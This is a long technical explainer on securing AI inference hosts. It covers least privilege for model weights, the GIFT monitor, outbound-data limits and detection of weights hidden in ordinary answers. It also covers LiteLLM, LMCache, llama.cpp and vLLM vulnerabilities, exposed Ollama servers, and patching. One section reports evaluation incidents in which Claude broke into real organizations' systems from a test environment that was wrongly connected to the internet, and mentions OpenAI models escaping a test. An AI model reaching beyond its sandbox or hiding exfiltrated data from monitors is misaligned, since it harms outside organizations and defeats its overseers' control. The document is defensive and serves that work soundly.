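The kernel checks ordinary permissions on the model's weight file only when a program opens it. If an administrator later withdraws the inference engine's permission, the copy of the weights already in GPU memory stays there.

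### A least-privilege inference server

Least privilege means giving each user and program only the permissions its task needs. An inference engine needs to read one model, use certain GPUs, receive requests and send answers.

The inference engine should run under its own account, without Linux capabilities, and no other program should share that account. On many Linux systems, processes under the same account can read each other's memory, so a log collector running under that account would give attackers a second route to the weights.

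The account that installs new versions of the weights should own them, and the engine should run under a different account that can only read them. Someone who controls the engine can still read the weights, but can't leave an altered model on the disk for the next restart.

Linux represents each GPU as a file, such as `/dev/nvidia0`. On a host with eight GPUs, an operator can give an engine that uses four of them access to only those four files. This protects other tenants' GPUs as long as the driver works correctly, but the engine also needs access to the driver's shared control files and could use them to attack the driver.

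A shell is a program that runs typed commands. The administrator can block logins to the engine's account and leave shells out of its container. This offers limited protection because vLLM runs on Python, and an attacker who controls it can run Python commands without a shell. However, an engine rarely needs to start a shell, so an attempt to do so is a good trigger for an alert, and Wiz recommends monitoring for it.

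An engine that downloads its weights from central storage needs a credential. If the credential is short-lived, valid for perhaps an hour, a thief who steals it can use it only until it expires. This helps less against an attacker who remains inside the engine, because they can request a new credential whenever the old one expires.

The remaining route to the weights is through administrators. Two-person approval requires a second authorized person to agree before the system carries out a sensitive command, such as copying the weights. This is entry AC-3(2) in NIST's catalogue, which advises organizations to consider rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. The SL5 draft also requires one of the two to hold the highest of its five staff clearances when the operation involves weights. It suggests enforcing two-person approval with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither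 person has all of it. An approval program on the inference host would be a poor substitute because anyone with root access there could switch it off.

### Does least privilege protect the weights?

The case for relying on this set-up has four premises:

1. A thief can copy the weights from a host only by reading them through a process.
2. The kernel refuses every read that its rules don't allow.
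3. The rules allow only the engine, and administrators acting in pairs, to read the weights.
4. The thief controls neither the engine nor a pair of administrators.

If all four assumptions are true, the thief can't copy the weights. The first is reasonable for remote attackers, but not for someone who removes a disk or finds a backup. The second fails when the kernel or the GPU driver has an exploitable flaw. An operator can check the third by listing the accounts, capabilities and SELinux rules that give access to the file, though it's easy to overlook backup and monitoring programs that run as root.

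The inference engine is the hardest component to defend because it must read the weights and also accepts input from strangers. An attacker who takes control of it can read the weights too. Red Hat acknowledges in its description of SELinux that an attacker who compromises a process gets the access that the administrator gave to that process. Such an attack is realistic, since Shi and colleagues ran their own code inside vLLM through a known flaw.

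The engine could give up its permission to read the model file once it has loaded the model. This would stop it from opening the file again, but it would still control the copy in GPU memory, which it uses for every answer.

Least privilege remains worthwhile because it reduces the number of programs whose flaws endanger the weights. Suppose 20 other programs on the host can read the weights, each has a 2 percent chance of being taken over in a given year, and the engine has a 10 percent chance. If these events are independent, the probability that an attacker takes over at least one is

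1 − 0.98²⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.40

In this invented example, the risk falls from 40 percent to 10 percent if only the engine can read the weights. The remaining 10 percent comes from the engine itself, so restricting other programs cannot reduce it. To lower the risk further, an operator has to make the engine harder to take over, move the weights out of its control, or limit what can leave the host after a break-in.

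### Users whom the kernel can't tell apart

File permissions also fail to separate the engine's users, because the kernel treats every prompt in a batch as belonging to the account `engine`. When Shi and colleagues made vLLM answer Bob with Alice's name, the engine read only memory it was allowed to read.

Access control regulates who can reach information. NIST's catalogue has a separate entry, AC-4, for information flow enforcement, which regulates where that information can travel. GIFT, a system that Shi and colleagues presented in August 2026, applies information flow enforcement to data on the GPU.

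GIFT takes control of the GPUs away from the inference engine and gives it to a small program called the monitor, which runs in a separate virtual machine. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with a key that only the user and the monitor have.
2. The engine schedules the request as usual, but it handles only encrypted tokens. It can do so because scheduling doesn't depend on what the tokens say.
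3. When the engine wants to run a GPU program, it sends a request to the monitor, which decrypts the tokens and looks up who owns each section of GPU memory involved.
4. The monitor checks a rule for that GPU program. If the program would mix two users' data, the monitor refuses to start it. Otherwise, it starts the program and records who owns the result.
5. The monitor encrypts each new token with its owner's key before returning it to the engine.

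GIFT's rules make it fast to track which user owns each piece of data. For example, one common GPU program adds the same set of model parameters to every row of a table in which each row belongs to one user. Conventional tracking would follow every number through seven instructions, which takes 7 × B × H operations for B rows of H numbers. GIFT's rule checks that the added numbers are model parameters, then copies the owner of each input row to the matching output row, which takes 2 × B + 1 operations. With 64 rows of 5,120 numbers, that is 129 operations instead of about 2.3 million. The monitor does this work on the CPU while the GPU runs earlier programs.

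In the attack on Alice and Bob, the GPU would have to combine Bob's request with Alice's part of the KV cache. The monitor would detect two owners and block the operation. Shi and colleagues argue from GIFT's design that it prevents such attacks. They measured its speed in experiments but did not report a detection rate.

GIFT reduced throughput by up to 4.1 percent on vLLM and 2.3 percent on DistServe, a research engine. GIFT used at most 1.24 additional CPU cores and 130 megabytes of memory. A second version, GIFT-CC, runs the monitor in a trusted execution environment, which removes the need to trust the host's operating system. GIFT-CC reduced throughput by up to 6.7 percent, or 10.7 percent with speculative decoding, a technique for generating several tokens at once. Most of the 10.7 percent came from the trusted execution environment itself, since GIFT-CC was at most 2.1 percent slower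 than an unmodified engine in the same kind of environment.

The weak point is the rules, which developers write partly by hand before using a tool to check that they include every data flow in the GPU program. Shi and colleagues covered 29 families of GPU programs, enough for the common models, but each new kind of program needs a new rule. If a program's source code is secret, developers have to infer the rule from the program's behavior and may miss something. GIFT also does not address side channels, such as information an attacker could learn from response times.

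GIFT's design suggests a way to limit the engine's access to the weights. Its monitor, which has 5,600 lines of code compared with vLLM's 146,000, loads the weights, so an attacker who took over the engine would no longer automatically have permission to read them. But Shi and colleagues designed GIFT to protect users' data and did not test it against theft of the weights.

### A hardware limit on outgoing data

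The SL5 draft's hardware limit on outgoing data, introduced above under entry SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", is meant for when permissions have already failed. A firewall on the host could impose a similar limit, but an attacker with root access could remove the firewall's limit. The hardware limit also works even if nobody notices the theft.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a 2026 paper on compressing the output of language models, states the principle simply: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The time a thief needs is the size of the weights in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so:

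At 1 gigabit per second: 8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

At 1 megabit per second: 8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

The bandwidth limit relies on the weights being much larger than the output that has to leave. A research group that reads a model's reports can manage with one megabit per second, but a public service might need more. A service that produced a million tokens per second at four bytes each would need 32 megabits per second, and a thief who used all of that capacity could copy a terabyte in under three days.

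To reduce output, the SL5 draft suggests that operators remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or combine results inside it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that compression helps the defender more than the thief, because text compresses very well and weights generally do not. If compression made the text in the example eight times smaller, the service would need only four megabits per second, and stealing the weights at that rate would take 23 days. Thieves can shrink weights too, so an operator should calculate the limit from the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief. Even so, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) ranks strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defenses.

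*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites Anthropic as a company that already limits outgoing data to protect its weights. It also recommends blocking any message from the inference server that doesn't answer an incoming request, so that a compromised engine can't start sending data on its own.

An attacker could still hide stolen data in ordinary-looking answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a method that checks, after each response, whether the model would have produced that text. On four models, it quickly caught every attacker who didn't know the random numbers that the model used to choose its words. Some attackers who did know them escaped detection for 250 responses by sending a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a terabyte from the service in the example would take more than eight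 years, but stealing a 256-bit cryptographic key would take about 8,500 tokens, the length of a few long answers.

### The LiteLLM attacks

A limit on outgoing data therefore does little to protect passwords and keys, and a gateway such as LiteLLM collects many of them. A gateway is useful because applications don't each need their own copy of the keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. They hold only "virtual keys", which the gateway issues and can cancel. But anyone who takes over the gateway gets all the passwords and keys it holds.

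Microsoft (2026) investigated such a case. The attackers probably combined two flaws, one that let a logged-in user run commands on the gateway and another that let outsiders get past the login. Their code then ran as part of the gateway, with all its permissions. It read the gateway's environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. These included the providers' keys, the gateway's master key and the login details for its database. The attackers used the database login to copy the virtual keys and more provider keys. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner and added their own login key so that they could return.

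Least privilege would have stopped the attackers from loading a kernel module to speed up their mining, because loading one requires the capability CAP_SYS_MODULE, which a gateway does not need. Stricter permissions on the host would not have prevented the theft of the providers' keys, because the gateway needs access to them.

Microsoft advises organizations to treat gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", on a par with their most sensitive systems. It recommends a dedicated account for the gateway, narrow database permissions, spending limits on virtual keys, and a firewall that allows outgoing connections only to approved services. It also recommends keeping the providers' keys in a managed secret store instead of in environment variables. That makes keys easier to replace, but it doesn't hide them from code inside the gateway. On Wiz's decoy servers, attackers took the master key from the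 running program's memory. Spending limits and narrow permissions on each key are more dependable because they still apply after a theft.

Getting into a gateway doesn't always take much skill. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported an intrusion into a LiteLLM gateway connected to Amazon's model service. One expert described the intrusion as a familiar pattern of password guessing against a login port open to the internet. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) found that nearly one in ten of about 3,000 public LiteLLM gateways accepted a default master key or required no authentication.

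Attackers also targeted LiteLLM's developers. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that malicious releases of the software may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations. A second attack in October tested both short-lived credentials and two-person approval. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account of it.

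On May 27, someone at the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running agents. Staff noticed and removed the file, but nobody revoked the key. On October 10, 136 days after the key was published, an attacker used it to enter the tool. A key that expired after a day, or even a month, would have stopped working by then.

The tool was meant to propose code changes, but its token had the full powers of the owner of the company's GitHub organization, which hosts LiteLLM's code. The token also bypassed multifactor login, because GitHub issues such tokens after the user has completed that login. The attacker used the token to steal tokens from two engineers.

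At LiteLLM, a release started by an engineer normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. Earlier in the week of the attack, the company had relaxed this rule to allow faster releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. On October 21, the attacker met this requirement with stolen tokens for two accounts, using one to start a malicious release and the other to approve it.

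The compromised LiteLLM release stayed on Python's public package index for about two hours. Wiz estimated that it was downloaded 49,000 times, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials could access.

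Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax or remove the approval rule anyway. An operator who relies on two-person approval to protect model weights therefore needs to tie each approval to a separate physical device and store the rule where no single account can change it.

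## Secure configuration and unsafe defaults

Secure configuration means setting up software so that it gives nobody more access than the work requires. A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting in a program that otherwise works as its developers intended, such as a default master key left in place on a LiteLLM gateway. An operator can correct the setting in minutes. A vulnerability is a mistake in the program's code, which usually only the developers can fix, so the operator may wait weeks for a patch.

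Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own computer, ships without any login, which can be seen as either a vulnerability or a design choice. GCVE (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records the missing login as CVE-2025-63389, a critical flaw that lets strangers manage the models on a server. But according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), the maintainers have made clear that they don't plan to add authentication. Ollama's developers are responsible for adding a login if its absence is a vulnerability, but if it is a design choice, every operator has to keep strangers out by other means.

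### Hardening baselines

A hardening baseline lists safe settings for one product, such as a particular version of Linux. The two best-known families are the CIS Benchmarks, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, and the Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs), from the US Defense Information Systems Agency. The US Department of Defense requires the STIGs for its own systems. A typical entry in either family gives the setting, the reason for it, a way to check it and a way to correct it, so software can audit many entries automatically.

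This detail fills a gap in broader lists of controls. RAND, for example, tells companies that build models into their products to "apply hardening standards to servers, APIs, and deployment environments" but names no settings. Four common ones are:

| Setting | Where it applies | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `PermitRootLogin no` | SSH, the usual program for remote logins on Linux | Attackers guessing root's password over the network. Administrators must log in under their own names first, so the logs show who acted |
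| `kernel.yama.ptrace_scope = 1` | Linux kernel | A process reading the memory of another process under the same account, unless it started that process |
| `--anonymous-auth=false` | The kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages containers on each host | Strangers sending the kubelet commands without identifying themselves |
| `runAsNonRoot: true` | A container's settings in Kubernetes | The container starting as root |

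The second setting is only a partial substitute for giving each program its own account, because it doesn't stop programs under one account from opening the same files.

Operators need to check each recommended setting against the software they run before applying it. The CIS Benchmarks for Linux recommend turning off IP forwarding, which lets a machine pass on traffic meant for others, but Kubernetes needs IP forwarding to deliver traffic to containers. An operator running Kubernetes therefore has to record an exception and explain it.

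General baselines for Linux and Kubernetes don't cover the software that distinguishes an inference host from other servers. For example, NVIDIA's driver by default creates GPU device files that every account on the host can read and write. The driver has an option to restrict this access, but Linux baselines don't cover it, and their usual search for world-writable files misses device files because it examines only regular files and directories. The baselines also don't specify which address an inference engine should listen on, whether it should require a key, or who may load or delete models.

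The CIS Benchmarks for Linux include a rule that only approved services may listen on the network. To apply it, an administrator has to know which ports an inference engine needs. An administrator who had copied a configuration from the developers' examples would probably approve whatever ports it opened.

### The LMCache flaw

LMCache is an open-source program that stores KV caches so that engines such as vLLM can reuse them. It can run inside a vLLM process or as a separate server that several workers share. The workers reach the separate server through a socket built with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. On October 7, 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed a flaw in this shared mode, CVE-2026-105192, and gave it a severity score of 9.8. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes how an attack works:

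1. The operator starts the server on an address that other machines can reach.
2. An attacker connects to the socket, which has no authentication.
3. The attacker sends a message containing data in pickle, the Python format that can carry commands. The server unpacks the data before it checks what type of message it has received, and this runs the attacker's commands.
4. The commands run with LMCache's own privileges. In the project's official container images, LMCache runs as root.

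Only the listening address setting breaks this chain at the start. By default, LMCache's shared server listens only on localhost, which other machines can't reach. But the project's example Kubernetes file makes the server listen on every network interface, so an operator who copied the file opened the socket to the network, perhaps without noticing. The example probably does this because each container normally has its own localhost, which workers in other containers can't reach.

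An operator who needs to share the cache between machines can't limit the port to localhost and has to restrict it to a trusted network instead. But if a firewall lets 50 machines connect, an attacker who breaks into any one of them can run code on the cache server.

The setting `runAsNonRoot: true` would have limited the damage, because Kubernetes would not have started the official image until the operator chose a non-root account. The attacker's code could still have reached the cached data.

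Changing the address blocks connections from other machines, but the flaw remains in the code. It affects every version from 0.3.9, released in October 2025, to 0.5.5, the latest stable version at the time of disclosure. No fixed version existed then, and no report of a fix seems to have appeared since, so operators should look for the CVE number in the release notes before they trust a newer version. JFrog also did not explain how operators could tell whether someone had already attacked their server.

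Cyberwarzone reports that the security company Oligo found the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle in other inference programs, including vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, and that the unsafe code had been copied from one to another. Operators can do more about some of these flaws than others. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) states that attackers could reach the socket in SGLang only if the operator had enabled a particular backup feature, so leaving it off was enough. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) describes a socket in ktransformers, another inference program, that listened on every interface. Its developers have since corrected the code. LightLLM, a third program, does not allow localhost, according to CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-26220* (2026), so the operator has to rely on a firewall or some other barrier outside the program.

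### How many model servers are open to the internet?

Scanners find exposed model servers by connecting to addresses across the internet and checking for a recognizable reply. Ollama, for example, normally uses port 11434 and responds to a simple web request with "Ollama is running". A more thorough scan then requests the list of models and may send a prompt to check whether one responds. Researchers can also search an index that a company has compiled from its own scans.

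*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) searched FOFA, an index of internet-connected systems, for 15 programs. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) used another index, Shodan. *Ollama Drama* (Censys, 2025) uses Censys' scans of all 65,535 possible ports, and *Silent Brothers* (SentinelLABS) reports a longer joint project with Censys.

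| Source | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 Ollama, 6,077 vLLM and 4,234 llama.cpp services |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100 Ollama hosts, or about 10,600 without likely decoys |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 different Ollama hosts |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 Ollama servers without authentication |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | More than 25,000 Ollama servers |

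Much of the difference comes from how long the researchers counted. SentinelLABS included every host that appeared at least once in 293 days, and 36 percent of them appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13 percent, produced nearly 76 percent of the observations. Many home internet connections also change address, so a long count can include the same computer more than once.

Apparent growth can also be misleading. In September 2025, the security group Cisco Talos found 1,139 Ollama servers on Shodan, and the same search returned more than 25,000 in April 2026. Improvements in Shodan's index probably explain most of this 22-fold increase, because Censys had already found 21,100 hosts in September 2025, although insecurestack attributes only part of the increase to indexing. Scans that check only port 11434 also miss servers, since Censys found more than a quarter of Ollama instances on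 other ports.

Some of the servers are decoys that security researchers set up to observe attacks. More than half of the 21,100 hosts were in one Amazon network. Over 70 percent of the hosts there ran 49 or more network services, an implausible number for an ordinary machine, while none at the hosting company Hetzner ran more than 26. Censys therefore excluded every host with more than 45 services, which halved the total. A decoy that imitates only Ollama would have passed this filter.

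Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built four decoys of this kind for *OllamaDrama*. The servers had no language model, but answered on port 11434 with plausible lists of models and realistic delays. Two could also solve simple sums, repeat a phrase on request and answer common prompts from a prepared list. A reply to a simple prompt therefore doesn't prove that a server is running a model.

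A reply to a test request at least shows that the port leads to something usable. Censys sent two questions to every model listed on its 10,600 remaining hosts, and about 1,500 hosts, or 14 percent, answered at least one. Hou and colleagues tested random samples of up to 384 services per program. Without logging in, they got a successful response to at least one type of request from 80 percent of Ollama services, 10 percent of llama.cpp services and 3 percent of vLLM services. These shares, applied to the totals in the table, suggest that about 125,000 Ollama, 430 llama.cpp and 170 vLLM services are open. However, only 57 percent of the Ollama sample responded to requests to generate text, and Hou and colleagues do not describe filtering out decoys.

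*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) similarly concludes that an open port alone is not enough to confirm an exposed Ollama server, so the study required evidence from both the program and its models. Its search of devices at the edge of networks that use IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, confirmed only one such server.

A scan can't reliably show whether a server that answers belongs to a company or is a student's test machine with a public model and no private files. Ollama reports "tool calling", which would let a model operate other software, for any model that supports it, whether or not the operator has connected any tools. SentinelLABS found that 48 percent of hosts advertised this ability and treats it as a sign of dangerous connections, but the figure doesn't show how many hosts had tools connected.

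Over 84 days from June 29, 2026, Elzer and colleagues recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses to decoys that imitated open servers, an average of 866 per decoy per day. About 79 percent only queried the server's models or version. Some requests probably came from harmless research scans, but others were clearly hostile. Attackers tried to install cryptocurrency miners, and disguised file paths as model names to reach cloud credentials and SSH keys. One altered a model's instructions so that it would ask users for bitcoin donations. Because the decoys could not be broken into the way a real server could, the study doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed.

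### Test environments with an open path to the internet

Settings also determine what a host can reach, which matters most when a model is using the host to attack other machines. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which Claude must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. The configuration was meant to ensure that Claude could reach only the machines in the exercise, and Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access.

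In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that machines in a cybersecurity test environment had been connected to the internet without its knowledge. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, ran the environment and was also unaware of the connection, which followed a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into real organizations' systems from this environment. Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, in its September assessment. Claude didn't need to exploit a flaw in the environment to get out, whereas OpenAI's models escaped from another test that summer through an unknown vulnerability.

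Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the environment's configuration. The prompt added no protection because it only repeated what the configuration was supposed to ensure. Anthropic now asks its partners to write instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment that may be false.

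Finding the error afterwards took far more work than checking for it beforehand would have. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident, which it found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incidents of similar severity.

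Anthropic's new rules for partners require an environment without internet access by default, where the only outside connection is to the model's API. Partners must verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape under close human supervision.

In the form used earlier for firewalls, the basic requirement might read:

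> Before each run, the operator shall confirm that no machine under the model's control can open a connection to any address except the model's API, and shall keep the dated results.

The test has to run on the same machines and under the same account as the model, since an administrator's laptop may have different network rules. It should try to reach an outside server by name and by numerical address, over both IPv4 and IPv6, and through any proxy or software mirror in the environment. Every attempt should fail. The test should also connect successfully to the model's API, because a broken test program would fail to reach outside servers even if the network allowed it.

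No test can try every address on the internet, so the operator also needs to export the firewall's rules and confirm that they reject outgoing traffic by default. An alarm for unexpected connections is a sensible addition, since somebody could change the rules during a run, and runs in the four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

### Vendors or operators?

The NSA holds organizations that deploy AI systems responsible for hardening them, but also advises them to prefer products that are secure by design. A later version of *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls for inference software that is secure by default. A vendor can protect every new installation by changing one default setting. Otherwise, thousands of operators have to find and correct it themselves, and many will never try. SentinelLABS traced 56 percent of the Ollama hosts it studied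 to telecom networks, which include home internet connections, and few people apply a hardening baseline at home.

Safe defaults have limits, because a vendor doesn't know who should be able to reach a server, and the operator can undo any default. SentinelLABS notes that Ollama listens only on localhost until someone changes one setting, while Hou and colleagues (2025) wrote that it was public by default. Both descriptions may have a basis, because Ollama's official container image listens on every interface, while the ordinary program doesn't. Thousands of exposures have occurred despite the ordinary program's safe default, though nobody knows how many more there would be without it.

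The sample results for vLLM also suggest that exposure depends on operators as well as defaults. Only 3 percent of its services answered without a login, although vLLM, too, requires no key unless the operator sets one. Its users are more likely to be professionals who put a gateway in front of it, but the figure may also be low because some of the pages FOFA matched were not working engines.

Vendors should treat example files and container images as defaults, as well as the settings in their code, because many operators start from an example. LMCache's default in the code was safe, but its example file was not. Vendors also have to provide a safe setting, which LightLLM reportedly didn't.

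Vendors can make it difficult to expose a server to the network without authentication. Redis, a widely used database, has a protected mode that refuses connections from other machines if the operator has set neither a password nor a specific listening address. An inference engine could likewise listen only on localhost until the operator sets a key. Someone who wanted to use a home model from their phone would have to complete one more step, but this is a small inconvenience compared with the risk of leaving the server open to everyone.

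Operators would still have to check their own networks, because no software vendor could have known whether Irregular's machines were supposed to reach the internet. Anthropic says it is treating the repairs as if they were its sole responsibility, which is a good rule when two companies share an environment and each might assume the other has tested it. Their contract should also name who runs the connection test and who can stop the evaluation if the test fails.

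## Patching operating systems, drivers and inference software

A patch is a change to a program's code that corrects a mistake in it. NIST's guide, SP 800-40, defines patching as identifying, prioritizing, acquiring and installing updates, then verifying the installation. A mitigation leaves the mistake in the code but makes it harder to reach. When JFrog disclosed a flaw in LMCache on October 7, operators had only mitigations, such as a firewall rule. By October 16, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed version 0.5.6 as the first without the flaw.

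### From inventory to rollback

A company that uses Kubernetes to run vLLM on 100 GPU hosts, for example, first needs an inventory of the kernel, driver, container runtime, engine and any optional features in use on each host. Version numbers can be misleading. llama.cpp uses build numbers such as b12658, but *CVE-2026-86317*, an entry in Debian's security tracker, lists vulnerable llama.cpp packages as 0.2.0 and 0.4.0, so a search for build numbers would miss them. Linux distributions also copy security fixes into older versions of programs, so a package with an old number may already contain the fix.

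The company then watches for advisories, which are notices that name a flaw, the versions it affects and the version that fixes it. Advisories can arrive late. VulnCheck reserved a CVE number for a critical flaw in llama.cpp on April 7, 2026, but did not publish the entry until August 21, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026). For those 136 days, a scanner that compared installed versions with published CVEs could not have reported the flaw.

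Triage means deciding which advisories to act on first. The severity score is a starting point, but it matters more whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and whether they can reach it on the company's own hosts. The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a catalogue of flaws known to be exploited, but the company needs its own inventory to determine whether its hosts are exposed. In November, The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reported that researchers had read 127 gigabytes of a DigitalOcean host's memory from inside a virtual machine. The flaw was in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and the attack worked on AMD machines with nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. A cloud provider that rents out such machines should patch them immediately, while a company whose hosts run no virtual machines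 can wait for its next regular kernel update.

The company should next test the update on one host of each hardware type. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) explains that a faulty update can leave the server running and requests succeeding while answers become slower or wrong. Besides checking that the engine starts, the company should therefore give the old and new versions the same questions and compare their speed and answers.

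Before updating a working host, the operator drains it. The load balancer stops sending requests to it, Kubernetes stops placing containers on it, and the inference engine finishes the answers in progress. By default, Kubernetes gives a container 30 seconds to stop before killing it, so the operator has to allow more time if its models take minutes to answer.

After the update, an administrator checks which version is running as well as which one is on the disk. A Linux host keeps running its old kernel until it restarts, even if the list of installed packages already shows the new one. If the new version fails, the company rolls back to the previous one. That also brings back the flaw, so the company has to block the affected port or feature until it has a working update.

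### Drivers, kernels and restarts

On a GPU host, updating one software layer can break another. NVIDIA's driver includes a kernel module that must be built for each new kernel version. If the build fails, the host restarts without working GPUs. The driver also includes libraries that programs load, and their version must match the module's. An automatic update can replace the libraries while the old module is still running. Engines already running continue to work, but new GPU programs fail to start, so an operator may not notice the problem until an engine restarts.

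The inference engine adds further dependencies. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on GPUs, requires a minimum driver version, and each build of vLLM requires a particular CUDA version. With version 0.20.0, vLLM switched its default build to CUDA 13.0 and moved to a new version of PyTorch, which the project called a breaking change. CUDA 13.0 needs a driver from NVIDIA's 580 series or later. An operator with an older driver had to update it first or choose a separate build for CUDA 12.9. As of July, Luu's team still produced builds for both CUDA versions.

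Restarting one host can interrupt training on many others, because a training job usually stops when any of its hosts leaves. If a job on 512 GPUs saves its progress every hour, an unplanned restart loses half an hour of work on average, or 256 GPU-hours. Saving just before draining the host avoids most of that loss, but the job still has to wait for the host to return or for a spare to replace it.

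Live kernel patching avoids some restarts. An administrator loads a module with corrected versions of kernel functions, and the kernel redirects calls from the old functions to the new ones. It switches each process over only when that process isn't in the middle of an old function. The inference engine keeps running, with the weights still in GPU memory.

Live patching works best for small corrections to the kernel's code. Fixes that change how the kernel arranges data in memory are much harder to apply live, because existing data still uses the old layout. Distributions therefore provide live patches only for selected serious flaws. These patches don't replace NVIDIA's driver, the machine's firmware or the inference engine. An administrator can sometimes reload the driver without restarting the host, but must first stop every program that uses the GPUs.

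Live patching can still spare providers that rent out virtual machines a lot of disruption. One month before the KVM report, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) described another kernel flaw, which let researchers read host memory from inside the sandboxes of Vercel, a cloud company. Without live patches, a virtual machine provider would have had to restart its hosts twice in two months.

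### A flaw in llama.cpp and a flaw in vLLM

CVE-2026-137567 is a flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server, an optional program that lets several machines share the work of running one model. The server listens on port 50052 and requires no login. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), an attacker can ask the server where its memory buffers begin, then command it to copy data to an empty tensor (a block of numbers with no elements). Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skips its bounds check for empty tensors, so the data lands at an address the attacker chose. This can crash the server or let the attacker run code.

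CVE-2026-116177 lets unauthenticated users exhaust a vLLM server's memory by sending a compressed image, which can take up far more memory once decompressed. A plain white image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels may be a file of less than 10 megabytes, but it takes up 7.5 gigabytes of memory at three bytes per pixel. vLLM's image library has a limit to prevent this. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reports that the code for one family of models, Nemotron-VL, changed this limit for the whole process, leaving memory use unbounded.

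| | llama.cpp's RPC server | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 9.8, or 9.3 on version 4 of CVSS | 7.5 |
| Introduced | Build b11450, around mid-September 2026 | Version 0.10.2, September 2025 |
| Fixed | Build b12658, November 24, 2026 | Version 0.25.0, by July 12, 2026 |
| Disclosed | November 26, 2026 | Reported October 26, 2026 |
| From introduction to fix | About 10 weeks | About 10 months |
| From fix to disclosure | 2 days | At least 106 days |

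The September date for llama.cpp is an estimate based on build numbers. The developers released b12604 on November 21 and b12658 three days later, an average of 18 builds a day. At that rate, b11450 came out about 67 days before the fix.

vLLM had fixed the flaw long before the week Ferris gave for the patch. The security section of vLLM's notes for 0.25.0, which were public by July 12, lists a fix for memory exhaustion by "image decompression-bomb", which matches the flaw. By the end of August, vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* was available. An operator who waited for the CVE instead of installing every release would have run a vulnerable server for more than three extra months, while any attacker could read about the fix in the notes.

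Ferris advised installing vLLM 0.25.0 or later, but by October an operator who installed 0.25.0 itself would have lacked fixes for other flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026) describes a flaw that lets a client with an account exhaust vLLM's memory by sending too many prompts in one request, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026) describes a milder one. vLLM fixed both only in 0.26.0. An advisory gives the minimum version that fixes its own flaw, so operators should also check whether later releases fix others.

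Updating doesn't always reduce the number of flaws. Someone who had kept a llama.cpp build from early September would have avoided the RPC flaw, which a later build introduced. But the old build would still have contained CVE-2026-137057, which Faisal also describes. That flaw dates back to build b7118 and lets anyone who can reach llama.cpp's web server hang it and exhaust its memory. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported ten more llama.cpp vulnerabilities that researchers presented in August.

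The llama.cpp RPC server is a special case because its flaws recur. Faisal cites an analysis that counts three critical flaws in about five weeks, and llama.cpp's own documentation describes the server as "fragile and insecure". Operators who don't need it should leave it off, which also protects them from flaws that haven't been discovered yet.

### When a fix undoes an earlier fix

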